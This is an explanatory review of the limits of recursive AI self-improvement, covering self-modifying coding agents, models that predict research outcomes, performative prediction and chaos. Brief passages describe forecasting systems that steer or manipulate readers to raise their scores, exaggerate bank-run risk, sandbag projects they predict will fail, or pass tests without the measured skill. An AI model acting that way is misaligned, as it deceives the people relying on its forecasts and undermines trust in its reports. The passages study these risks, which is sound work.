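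Only part of the gain came from agents becoming better at improving agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* includes a comparison version in which the original agent made every change, so improvements never fed back into the process. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), a secondary analysis, lists that version's best SWE-bench score as 39%. By that figure, 19 of the 30 points the full system gained did not need recursion. On Polyglot, the full system scored 38% and the version without feedback scored 28%, a difference of five tasks out of 50.

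The archive mattered more. When each agent could build only on the latest working version, the best SWE-bench score was 23%. Two ancestors of the best final agent had scored worse than their parents, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them. Even testing a change didn't reveal what it would make possible later.

Tests also can't detect flaws in properties they don't measure, such as safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that the self-improvement loop could amplify such flaws over successive generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which they ran in isolated environments.

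### A good score is a poor guide to descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself, since self-modification is a programming task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Using the finished family trees from several searches, they compared the score that guided each search with the best result an agent's descendants later reached.

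One of the searches used the method from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), or SICA, in which the best agent so far always makes the next change. Wang and colleagues' method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The table gives the final agent's score and the correlations, weighted by the number of tests behind each estimate. The starting agent scored 40% on the SWE-bench tasks and 20.3% on Polyglot.

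| Method | Correlation with descendants' best result, SWE-bench | The same, Polyglot | Final score, SWE-bench | Final score, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin | 0.29 | 0.38 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley | 0.78 | 0.63 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates a clade's promise by adding up every test that its members have passed or failed:

estimate = passes ÷ (passes + failures)

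It draws a random number for each clade from the range of success rates that fit the evidence, then modifies the agent whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with few tests may be better than its estimate suggests, and its wide range gives it a chance of being chosen even when another clade has a higher estimate. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates creating agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a batch of tests at once, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine can stop testing an agent after a few failures and use the effort elsewhere. It creates another agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents. On the SWE-bench tasks, it used 517 hours of processor time for 800 tests, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin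 Gödel Machine.

Wang and colleagues also proved a link to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. An agent's true clade value is the expected performance of the best agent its clade will contain when the search ends. Anyone who knew this value could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, provided that proofs use no resources, tests are repeatable, each modification uses one unit of budget and only the final agent matters. But nobody knows the true value, because it is itself a forecast about successors that do not exist yet.

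The high correlations in the bottom row also don't show that the method can predict in advance, because each estimate relied on descendants that the system had already built and tested, even though Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best one. The method has no information about a new agent without any tests, so the average draw is one half whatever the change was.

The gain in final scores is also small, since 56.7% and 53.3% differ by only two of the 60 tasks. A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks gives better evidence that the improvement is real. After 8,000 tests, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On unseen tasks from a related benchmark, the final agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor.

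*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system in which agents make better-informed changes to their own code. Before an edit, an agent can compare its attempts at two tasks, or its own attempt at a task with another agent's attempt at the same task. If two failures have a common cause, the comparison narrows down the possible faults. In the paper's simplified model, the chance that an edit removes a fault is the chance of repairing a fault once it is found, multiplied by the share of suspected faults that are real. The system raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights.

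A large rise in an agent's score still doesn't show that it has become a better improver. To test that, researchers have to give an earlier and a later agent the same starting material and see which produces the better successor. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reviews such tests. In one, a system called AIDE² compared an agent it had discovered with one designed by people, running each as the improver three times. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, which AIDE²'s developers reported as inconclusive. In another, an improver that had improved itself did better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

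### Predicting research results before the experiment

If a system could tell which ideas will work, it could skip many of these trials. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) measured how well models do this. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results and asked models which method had done better on more benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better method with the pair presented in either order.

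OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, and the other leading models tested, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, which raised its accuracy to 77%. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas hardly affected its predictions, though it did slightly favour longer and more complicated ideas.

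For a human baseline, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing. Five of them judged each of the 45 pairs, working only in their own field and taking about nine minutes per judgement. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of pairs, compared with 64.4% for the system. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, raised the human score to 60%, two pairs behind the system. The experiment is good evidence that the task is hard for experts, but much weaker evidence that the system beats the best of them.

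The most relevant test used unpublished ideas, some from people and some from AI, each of which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out. The system being tested picked the winner in 21 of 33 comparisons (63.6%) between a new idea and its baseline. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in twelve. The result is consistent with some real skill at judging new ideas, but 33 comparisons are too few to establish it.

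*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained for this kind of comparison match or beat leading general models. The outcomes come from public leaderboards in language processing. Like Wen and colleagues, its researchers suggest using the predictor to guide automated research, but they have not yet measured how much it would help.

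Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, put a predictor inside a self-improvement loop. In each run, their system first tested 96 changes to a coding agent and used the results to fit a simple scoring formula. At each of the next 24 steps, it scored eight proposed changes without running them and tested only the most promising one. Darzi and colleagues compared it with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents, giving both the same total number of tests.

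The predictor's final agents scored higher on average than the other method's in all four combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.1 to 2.7 percentage points. With GPT-4o on a set of short Python problems, the lead was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7, so chance could explain it. The formula's ranking of untested changes correlated only weakly with their measured results (0.18 to 0.34). Even so, 24 chosen successors did about as well as the 144 or 176 that the other method built. But the system first had to test 96 initial changes, which used about two-thirds of the budget or more.

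### How trials limit speed

A system has to test ideas when it can't predict whether they will work. Suppose that one idea in ten works. Without prediction, a laboratory would need an average of ten trials per success. A forecaster that correctly classified 77% of good ideas and 77% of bad ones would recommend about 28 ideas out of 100, of which about eight would work, so the laboratory would need fewer than four trials per success. At 64% accuracy, it would need about six. These figures are illustrative, not measured, because choosing the better of two ideas is a different task from judging one idea alone.

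Running fewer trials saves compute, but it doesn't always save time. With enough compute, a laboratory can run ten independent experiments in the time it takes to run one. It has to run them in sequence when each depends on the last, as when an agent has to exist before it can create a successor. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks, even though it only changed the program around a fixed model. Trials that require training a new model take much longer, so they add more to the generation time, the time the feedback loop takes to complete one cycle.

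The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that such obstacles will prevent a fast take-off. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter, he accepts that AI is already improving AI and that it will automate much of the engineering and routine model research. But he expects losses to grow as companies add more compute and agents, so that progress looks closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. He gives three reasons:

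- Narrow targets. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's prediction error. The best researchers make many changes work together without damaging the model elsewhere, which Lambert considers a very different skill.
- Diminishing returns from more agents. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and someone has to give them useful work. A researcher may manage three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to meet the same problem.
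- Control of resources. People decide which projects get compute, and Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to hand AI systems billions of dollars' worth for experiments that they run from start to finish.

For the limit on parallel work, Lambert refers to Amdahl's law from computer design. If a share p of the work can be divided among n agents, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

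If 90% of the work can be divided among agents, even a million of them would make the job less than ten times as fast. According to Lambert, the part that can't be divided is mostly the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed for experiments.

Research taste can improve too. If AI gets better at choosing experiments, the part that Lambert treats as fixed will shrink. Wen and colleagues' results partly support this possibility, because their system used past papers to learn a skill that most of their experts lacked. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* also partly addresses the problem of duplicated work, since its agents learn from one another's attempts. Adding agents then produces better evidence as well as more proposals.

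Neither result addresses Lambert's point about narrow targets. Wen and colleagues tested whether one method beats another on about three benchmarks, a question much easier to specify than whether twenty changes will work together in a large new model. Better taste also doesn't give an AI system control over a company's compute, though it reduces how much compute each success needs.

Taste learned from past results may also be least useful for the discoveries that matter most to take-off. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge ended in September 2021, scored only 53.7% after the same training, compared with 77% for GPT-4.1. Wen and colleagues suspect that weaker reasoning and outdated knowledge both lowered its score. A discovery that changed how AI research works could make even a current model's knowledge outdated, and researchers would have to run new trials before people or models could learn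 to predict the results.

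## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

An AI system that plans its own improvement acts on its forecasts, and those actions affect whether the forecasts come true. For example, a laboratory that expects a training method to fail won't fund it, and without funding the method can't succeed. A forecast that changes its own outcome because someone acts on it is called a performative prediction. Economists asked whether such predictions can be correct long before the question came up for AI. A correct prediction often exists, but a forecaster may be unable to find it, and a reward for accuracy can favour a different forecast.

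### Whether a public forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), he reasoned that people would respond to any forecast published with enough authority, and their responses would change the economy. He thought this problem affected all predictions about society, but not predictions about nature.

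A prediction can prevent or cause the outcome it predicts. If a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and the traffic gets heavier. If depositors hear that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), the sociologist Robert Merton used a fictitious bank run to illustrate the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", which he coined in 1948.

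Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, gave a more hopeful answer than Morgenstern. They distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the forecast p. The public forecast is correct if:

R(p) = p

A forecast that satisfies this equation is a fixed-point forecast. In 1954, Herbert Simon studied the same problem for elections, where voters may join the expected winner or rally to the expected loser. All three economists concluded that a fixed-point forecast exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

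Even if publishing a forecast of a candidate's vote share changes that share, at least one possible forecast would be correct, provided the share varies continuously with the forecast. The actual share can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the share therefore starts at or above it and ends at or below it, and because the share never jumps, the two must be equal somewhere along the way. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once. Under the theorem, any continuous rule that maps a solid region, such as a cube, into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

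The proof fails if the reaction to the forecast is discontinuous. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an event is certain to happen if its forecast probability is below one half, and certain not to happen otherwise. No forecast is correct, as with the contrary machine in the diagonal argument. A forecaster who always predicts the last outcome will alternate between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

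*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think the 1954 proofs rarely apply because the continuous reactions they assume are unrealistic. This criticism is weaker for large crowds. Each voter may switch at a definite threshold, but the thresholds differ, so the total changes gradually. The criticism is stronger when only a few people decide. For example, if a company's rule is to halt a training run once the forecast risk exceeds 10%, a small increase in the forecast can stop the run.

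Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Randomising the forecast can help when the outcome's response to the forecast has a jump, much as random answers keep a reflective oracle consistent. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, considers an event whose true probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number will be right on average. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can efficiently learn such randomised forecasts however abruptly the outcome reacts, if the outcome is bounded.

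A forecast that is right on average may still be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, the randomised forecast is no more informative than a coin toss, with an average squared error of about 0.25. If the forecaster announced 0% instead, the true probability would be 1%, so the forecast would be slightly wrong. But its average squared error would be only 0.01, and people would know almost exactly what to expect.

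### Finding the fixed point

Even when a fixed-point forecast exists, a forecaster who doesn't know how people will react has to search for it. The obvious method is to publish a forecast, observe the outcome and use that outcome as the next forecast.

Suppose a navigation service forecasts that f cars a minute will use a road, and the actual number is:

traffic = 60 − 0.5f

Each extra car in the forecast deters half a car. The fixed point is 40, since 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. Now suppose that drivers react more strongly:

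traffic = 60 − 1.5f

The fixed point is now 24, because 60 − 1.5 × 24 = 24. The table shows what happens when the service repeatedly corrects its forecast, starting at 30 with the weak reaction and at 25 with the strong one.

| Round | Weak reaction: forecast | Weak reaction: traffic | Strong reaction: forecast | Strong reaction: traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 45 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 26.3 |
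| 3 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 41.3 | 39.4 | 20.6 | 29.1 |

With the weak reaction, each correction halves the distance to the fixed point, so the forecast approaches 40. With the strong reaction, each correction multiplies the distance by 1.5, even though the service started only one car away. Traffic can't fall below zero, so the forecast eventually alternates between zero and 60 cars a minute. A forecast of 24 would have been correct every time, but an observer might conclude that the traffic is unpredictable.

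Smaller corrections solve this problem. If the service moves its forecast only halfway towards the last outcome, each new forecast has a quarter of the previous error, and the forecast settles at 24. But smaller corrections don't help when the reaction is self-fulfilling and traffic changes by more than the forecast does. If traffic were 1.5f − 12, the fixed point would again be 24, but a forecast of 25 would lead to traffic of 25.5, and any step towards that outcome would move the forecast further from 24. The service would then have to estimate the reaction rule and calculate the fixed point from it.

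### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues extended this analysis to machine learning in 2020. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank's next model then learns from data that the previous model helped to create. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals:

- Performative stability: the model has the lowest possible error on the data that result from its own use. Retraining on those data would produce the same model.
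- Performative optimality: the model has the lowest possible error after people react to it, when each alternative is also judged on the data that its own use would produce.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time if the forecast were 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes the true chance 75%. But a forecast of about 83%, which makes the true chance about 77%, has a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. The higher forecast overstates the chance of heads, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds.

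Repeated retraining is the machine-learning version of the traffic service's corrections. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model if:

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε, the sensitivity of the data, is the most the data can shift for a given change in the model. γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the direction in which training pushes the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the traffic example with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5 or 1.5, so the condition gives the same answer as the table. When predictions have little influence, stable and optimal models are also close together.

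If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Large neural networks generally don't meet the condition on γ, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining them will settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that without such conditions, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute. But it also shows that procedures that keep regret low lead to stability, even if predictions influence the data in arbitrary ways. Regret is the gap between a learner's total error and that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes similar stability results for retrained language models.

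Stability is weak evidence that a model is good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that result from using the model never contradict it. Suppose a system in an automated laboratory wrongly predicts that a family of training methods will fail, and a company tests only the methods the system recommends. Every result may match the system's predictions while the mistake goes unnoticed. To find it, the company would have to use some compute to test methods that the system predicts will fail.

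### When the environment sees the forecast first

*Introspective Forecasting* (Michael, IJCAI 2015) analyses forecasters whose announced predictions can affect the outcome. In its model, a forecaster observes the state of the world and announces a prediction, which becomes part of that state. The laws of the environment then determine the next state, and the prediction is correct if it matches the result. An introspective forecaster accounts for its own announcement, while an extrospective forecaster predicts what would happen without one.

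Michael proved that introspective forecasting is impossible in the worst case, because if the environment can distinguish two possible announcements, there are laws under which every forecaster is always wrong. But most environments don't follow such laws, so he also measured how often success is possible. If 80% of the situations that arise have at least one prediction that would come true after being announced, the best possible forecaster is right 80% of the time.

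Learning to be that forecaster is harder than ordinary learning because a failed prediction doesn't reveal what the right one was. Suppose a forecaster announces A and sees B. Had it announced B, the outcome might have been C. Michael's solution resembles a randomised medical trial:

1. The forecaster announces predictions at random and records what follows each one.
2. It uses these records to learn how the environment turns one state into the next.
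3. In a new situation, it tries each possible announcement in its learned model and picks one that the model expects to come true.

This works whenever the laws of the environment can be learned from examples. But when the possible predictions have no useful structure, the time needed grows at least in proportion to their number. The trials also require actually announcing predictions, which has consequences that may be acceptable for traffic but not for predictions of a bank run.

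### Rewards for accurate predictions

Several fixed-point forecasts may exist, and a forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Economists encountered this problem in the 1980s when they studied "sunspot" equilibria, in which an irrelevant signal can determine which of several self-consistent expectations people adopt.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the true chance is:

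p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This gives three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the AI repeatedly updates its forecast to match the true chance, a forecast that starts slightly below 60% falls to 10%, and one that starts slightly above 60% rises to 90%. The same bank could therefore end up fairly safe or close to collapse, and the forecast would match the true chance in either case.

A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that a forecaster who can't influence events expects the best grade by reporting its true beliefs. One common version, the quadratic score, is twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. In the bank example, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82, so the rule gives the AI no reason to prefer the forecast that leaves a run unlikely, although everyone else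 would prefer it. The AI gets its highest expected score, about 0.89, by announcing that a run is certain, which exaggerates the danger but also raises the true chance of a run to about 95%.

The bank example illustrates a general problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every scoring rule that ordinarily rewards honest forecasts more than any others can sometimes score another forecast above the fixed point, even when there is only one fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simple simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they could design scoring rules that make these errors as small as they like if the forecast's influence has a known limit. They proved that this is impossible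 when there are more than two outcomes.

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story Demski published online in 2019, explores the same worry through an imaginary machine that answers almost any question about the future. Such a machine can reduce its errors by understanding the world better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by making the world easier to predict, which they call steering. It could steer people without wanting power over them. If people often ask it what they will do next and then take its answers as suggestions, their behaviour becomes more regular and the answers become more accurate.

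Whether a real system learns to steer depends heavily on its training. If a company trains a model to predict data it has already collected, the model can't earn a better score by changing those data. Repeated retraining of this kind tends towards stable models, if it settles at all. But if the company publishes the model's forecasts and rewards the model when the outcomes match them, training directly favours steering. An agent that both predicts the results of plans and carries them out has even more scope to steer. It could, for instance, forecast that a project will fail and then make little effort, or choose only projects whose results are easy to foresee.

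Oesterheld and colleagues also examined training methods that don't reward steering. They showed that repeated retraining, low-regret learning and prediction markets can lead to forecasts at or near a fixed point. These methods favour honest forecasts, but when there are several fixed points, they don't ensure that the forecaster reaches a desirable one.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different solution, a "counterfactual oracle". A random process occasionally hides the system's answer from everyone until the outcome is known, and the system receives a reward only for these hidden answers, so it can't increase the reward by influencing readers. It therefore learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which makes it an extrospective forecaster in Michael's sense.

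This removes the incentive to manipulate readers through the forecast, but the answer may be of little use for planning. A developer who asks how good the next model will be usually intends to act on the answer, but the oracle predicts what would happen if the developer never saw it. Hiding answers also means the developer has to make some decisions without them. The method works best for questions whose outcomes don't depend much on whether anyone reads the answer.

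### When the predictor is also being rewritten

Most of these results assume that the reaction rule doesn't change. In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, using the same predictive model at two times must produce the same distribution of data. A self-improvement loop breaks this assumption, because each new generation of AI may respond differently to the same forecast. A weak AI system might ignore a prediction that an experiment will fail, while its successor might cancel the experiment or redesign it so that it works.

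If the rule changes slowly, repeated correction can still work reasonably well. Suppose the rule starts as 60 − 0.5f and the 60 rises by 6 each round. The fixed point then rises by 4 each round, and a forecaster that always repeats the last outcome settles into forecasting 4 too low, with an error that stays constant instead of growing.

A change in the strength of the reaction is more serious. If the 0.5 became 1.5, the forecaster's corrections would increase its errors instead of reducing them. If the change were gradual, the forecaster would have some warning, because its errors would shrink more slowly each round before they began to grow. If a new generation reacted much more strongly from the start, there would be no warning, and a long record of accurate forecasts about earlier generations would be misleading.

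The forecaster also has few chances to learn the new rule. In Perdomo's method for learning randomised forecasts, the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many rounds. That is practical for small changes to the software around a fixed model, which a system can test thousands of times, but not for whole generations of models. If each training run takes three months, a hundred generations take 25 years, and the reaction rule may change with each generation.

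Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later models in which the reaction to a forecast can change, either because its effect depends on earlier events or because people lose trust after inaccurate predictions. They also report a result closer to self-improvement, that retraining a generative model partly on its own output converges if the share of generated data is small enough. A loop in which AI does most of the work may exceed that share.

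In principle, a forecaster could handle a changing rule by treating the system's design as part of the state of the world. One fixed law would then determine how each design reacts to a forecast and which design comes next. But to learn that law, the forecaster would have to know how designs that nobody has built will respond, including designs more capable than itself. Vingean uncertainty makes those responses hard to predict in detail.

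Developers could instead keep the forecaster fixed while they improve the other systems. Its record would be easier to interpret because every forecast would come from the same model. However, the reaction rule could change, since it also depends on the systems that read the forecasts, which would still be changing.

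## How far ahead a complex environment can be predicted

Forecasts can fail even when nobody reacts to them. Weather forecasts don't affect the weather, yet meteorologists can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month, because the weather is chaotic. Some researchers argue that chaos also limits how much an AI system gains by becoming more intelligent.

### Chaos and the predictability horizon

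A system is chaotic if small errors in what a forecaster knows about its present state grow exponentially over time. If the error starts at δ and grows at a rate λ, then after a time t it is:

error = δ × e^(λt)

Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The predictability horizon T is the time at which the error reaches Δ:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better data reduce δ, but because of the logarithm, each tenfold reduction adds only the same amount of time to the horizon. Halving the growth rate λ would double the horizon, but λ usually depends on the system rather than the forecaster.

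Physicists call 1/λ the Lyapunov time. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts it at less than a second for chaotic activity in neurons and probably at least 100,000 years for the slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle. Even if the mantle is chaotic, its chaos doesn't limit forecasts on a human timescale.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how errors grow in a simple case. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the next. If two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they hit its curved surface at slightly different angles and leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. When they reach the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is five times the original distance.

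The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. Once it exceeds the radius of a disk, nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. With λ = ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, the formula gives these horizons:

| Error in the ball's starting position | Longest useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 bounces |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 bounces |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 11.9 bounces |

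Data a thousand times better buy only about 4.3 more bounces.

Heninger treats 12 bounces as the limit for any intelligence because he thinks nobody can place a ball more precisely than the width of an atom. He bases this partly on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but that reasoning is doubtful for such a heavy object. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre a second, a rough calculation from the principle alone gives a limit of about 22 bounces. That calculation assumes a starting error some ten million times smaller than Heninger's, yet it adds only about ten bounces.

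Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that detailed weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Short-range forecasts have improved steadily, and Heninger and Johnson guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder.

Beyond the prediction horizon, a forecaster can often still predict averages. Nobody knows what the weather in Paris will be on a given day next July, but it will probably be warmer than in January. Averages help less when they themselves change chaotically, or when a system can settle into very different patterns depending on how it starts.

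### From unpredictability to a limit on self-improvement

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, attributes the argument for a limit on intelligence to Monica Anderson (2010) and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016). Lawrence compared intelligence with the precision of machine tools, which can improve but never become infinite. Applied to self-improvement, the argument runs:

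1. To choose its actions well, an agent has to predict their consequences.
2. Many systems that matter, such as weather, economies and brains, are chaotic or too complex to simulate.
3. In such systems, predicting a little further ahead takes many times more data and computing power.
4. People are already close to the point where further gains become tiny.
5. Therefore, making an AI more intelligent soon stops paying once it has passed human level.

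The claim that predictions get harder to make the further ahead they reach has the best support, because it follows from the formula wherever a system is chaotic. It is less clear how many important systems are chaotic. AI Impacts notes that chaos is hard to prove in complicated systems such as food webs, and that neurons behave chaotically only in some conditions.

The weakest premise is that people are already close to the limits on prediction. Sotala replied that these limits are real, but that their existence is no reason to think people are near them. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals all restrict human intelligence. It would be a coincidence if these constraints capped intelligence just where more of it would stop being useful.

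Sotala also cites superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run. They predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Superforecasters mostly had the same public information as everyone else, so the other participants were probably held back by how they used the evidence, not by chaos. If chaos had been the limit, tripling the horizon through better data would have required cubing the ratio Δ/δ, for example from a thousand to a billion. The comparison doesn't show how much more accurate than superforecasters a forecaster could be.

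Sotala also called it plausible in the abstract of his 2016 draft that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks, but he left this claim out of the abstract of a later version. An argument that AI capability has a high upper limit doesn't show how quickly a system would reach it.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, while long-term goals depend on rules of thumb, so people with AI advisers could compete with a superintelligent AI. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts considers their conclusion unlikely, because finding good rules of thumb is also difficult. The Swedish pattern could also arise if leaders need charisma as well as intelligence.

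### Acting without a long forecast

Good action also doesn't always require prediction, because an agent can often avoid what it can't predict. Skilled pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. Heninger describes this as avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. A reader of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* on the forum LessWrong replied that control usually works this way. Another reader, commenting on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argued that a capable system would make plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable.

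Sometimes an agent can remove a system's chaos altogether. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but vibrating its pivot fast enough can hold it upright, where its position is easy to predict.

An agent can also react as events unfold. Suppose a machine measures a pinball's position to within 0.1 mm and can nudge the ball after every two bounces. If the error grows 25-fold between nudges, it reaches 2.5 mm before the next measurement brings it back to 0.1 mm. The machine could keep the ball in play indefinitely, even if it could not predict the ball's position five bounces ahead.

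These methods require an agent that can act often and correct its mistakes. An agent with one chance to act has to rely on its first forecast. Chaos is therefore a good objection to stories in which an AI sets off a long chain of events ending in catastrophe with one carefully chosen remark, but a poor objection to stories in which the AI keeps watching and adjusting. AI Impacts calls the first kind of story ridiculous.

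### Rivals that adapt

Markets are hard to predict partly because traders are trying to predict them. When one trader finds a profitable pattern, others exploit it too, and the pattern disappears. AI Impacts therefore suggests modelling markets as "anti-inductive" rather than as chaotic. The formula for the predictability horizon doesn't apply to markets, because how fast errors grow depends on how well everyone else is forecasting.

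In a competitive environment, a more intelligent agent can also profit from seeing slightly further ahead than its rivals, even if none of them can see far, but only until they catch up. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer behind Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably helped, and the profit also depended on other traders' mistakes. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky predicts that AI systems will soon dominate such markets, in which case the same skill will earn much less.

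AI research is less exposed to chaos than most activities. Training amplifies tiny differences, so two runs that start from slightly different random numbers end with different weights, but their average error is usually almost the same, much as two years with different weather have a similar climate. Developers can also save a run, return to it and repeat an experiment. Sotala adds that an AI could master fields such as mathematics and software security largely without interacting with the outside world. Chaos may therefore limit what a very capable AI can do in the world without slowing AI research much.

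Adaptation is a bigger problem for AI research. A model may learn to pass a test without gaining the skill the test is meant to measure, so its score becomes a worse guide to its ability. Rival companies also respond to one another's releases, and governments respond to the companies. These reactions matter most to an outside forecaster. When a system chooses between two experiments, the usual obstacle is that nobody yet understands the methods well enough to know which will work, rather than chaos or rivalry.

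### How well AI systems forecast world events

The best AI systems now forecast world events a few weeks or months ahead about as well as the best individual people. One of the main tests is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. A program generates half of the questions, the "dataset" questions, from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, the "market" questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and are often about one-off events.

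FRI uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty because forecasters don't all answer the same questions.

Superforecasters had the best adjusted score, 0.081, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of results from the forecasting platform Metaculus and elsewhere. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the gap at 0.017, about a year of progress, and projected that models would catch up in November 2026 (95% interval: January 2026 to November 2027).

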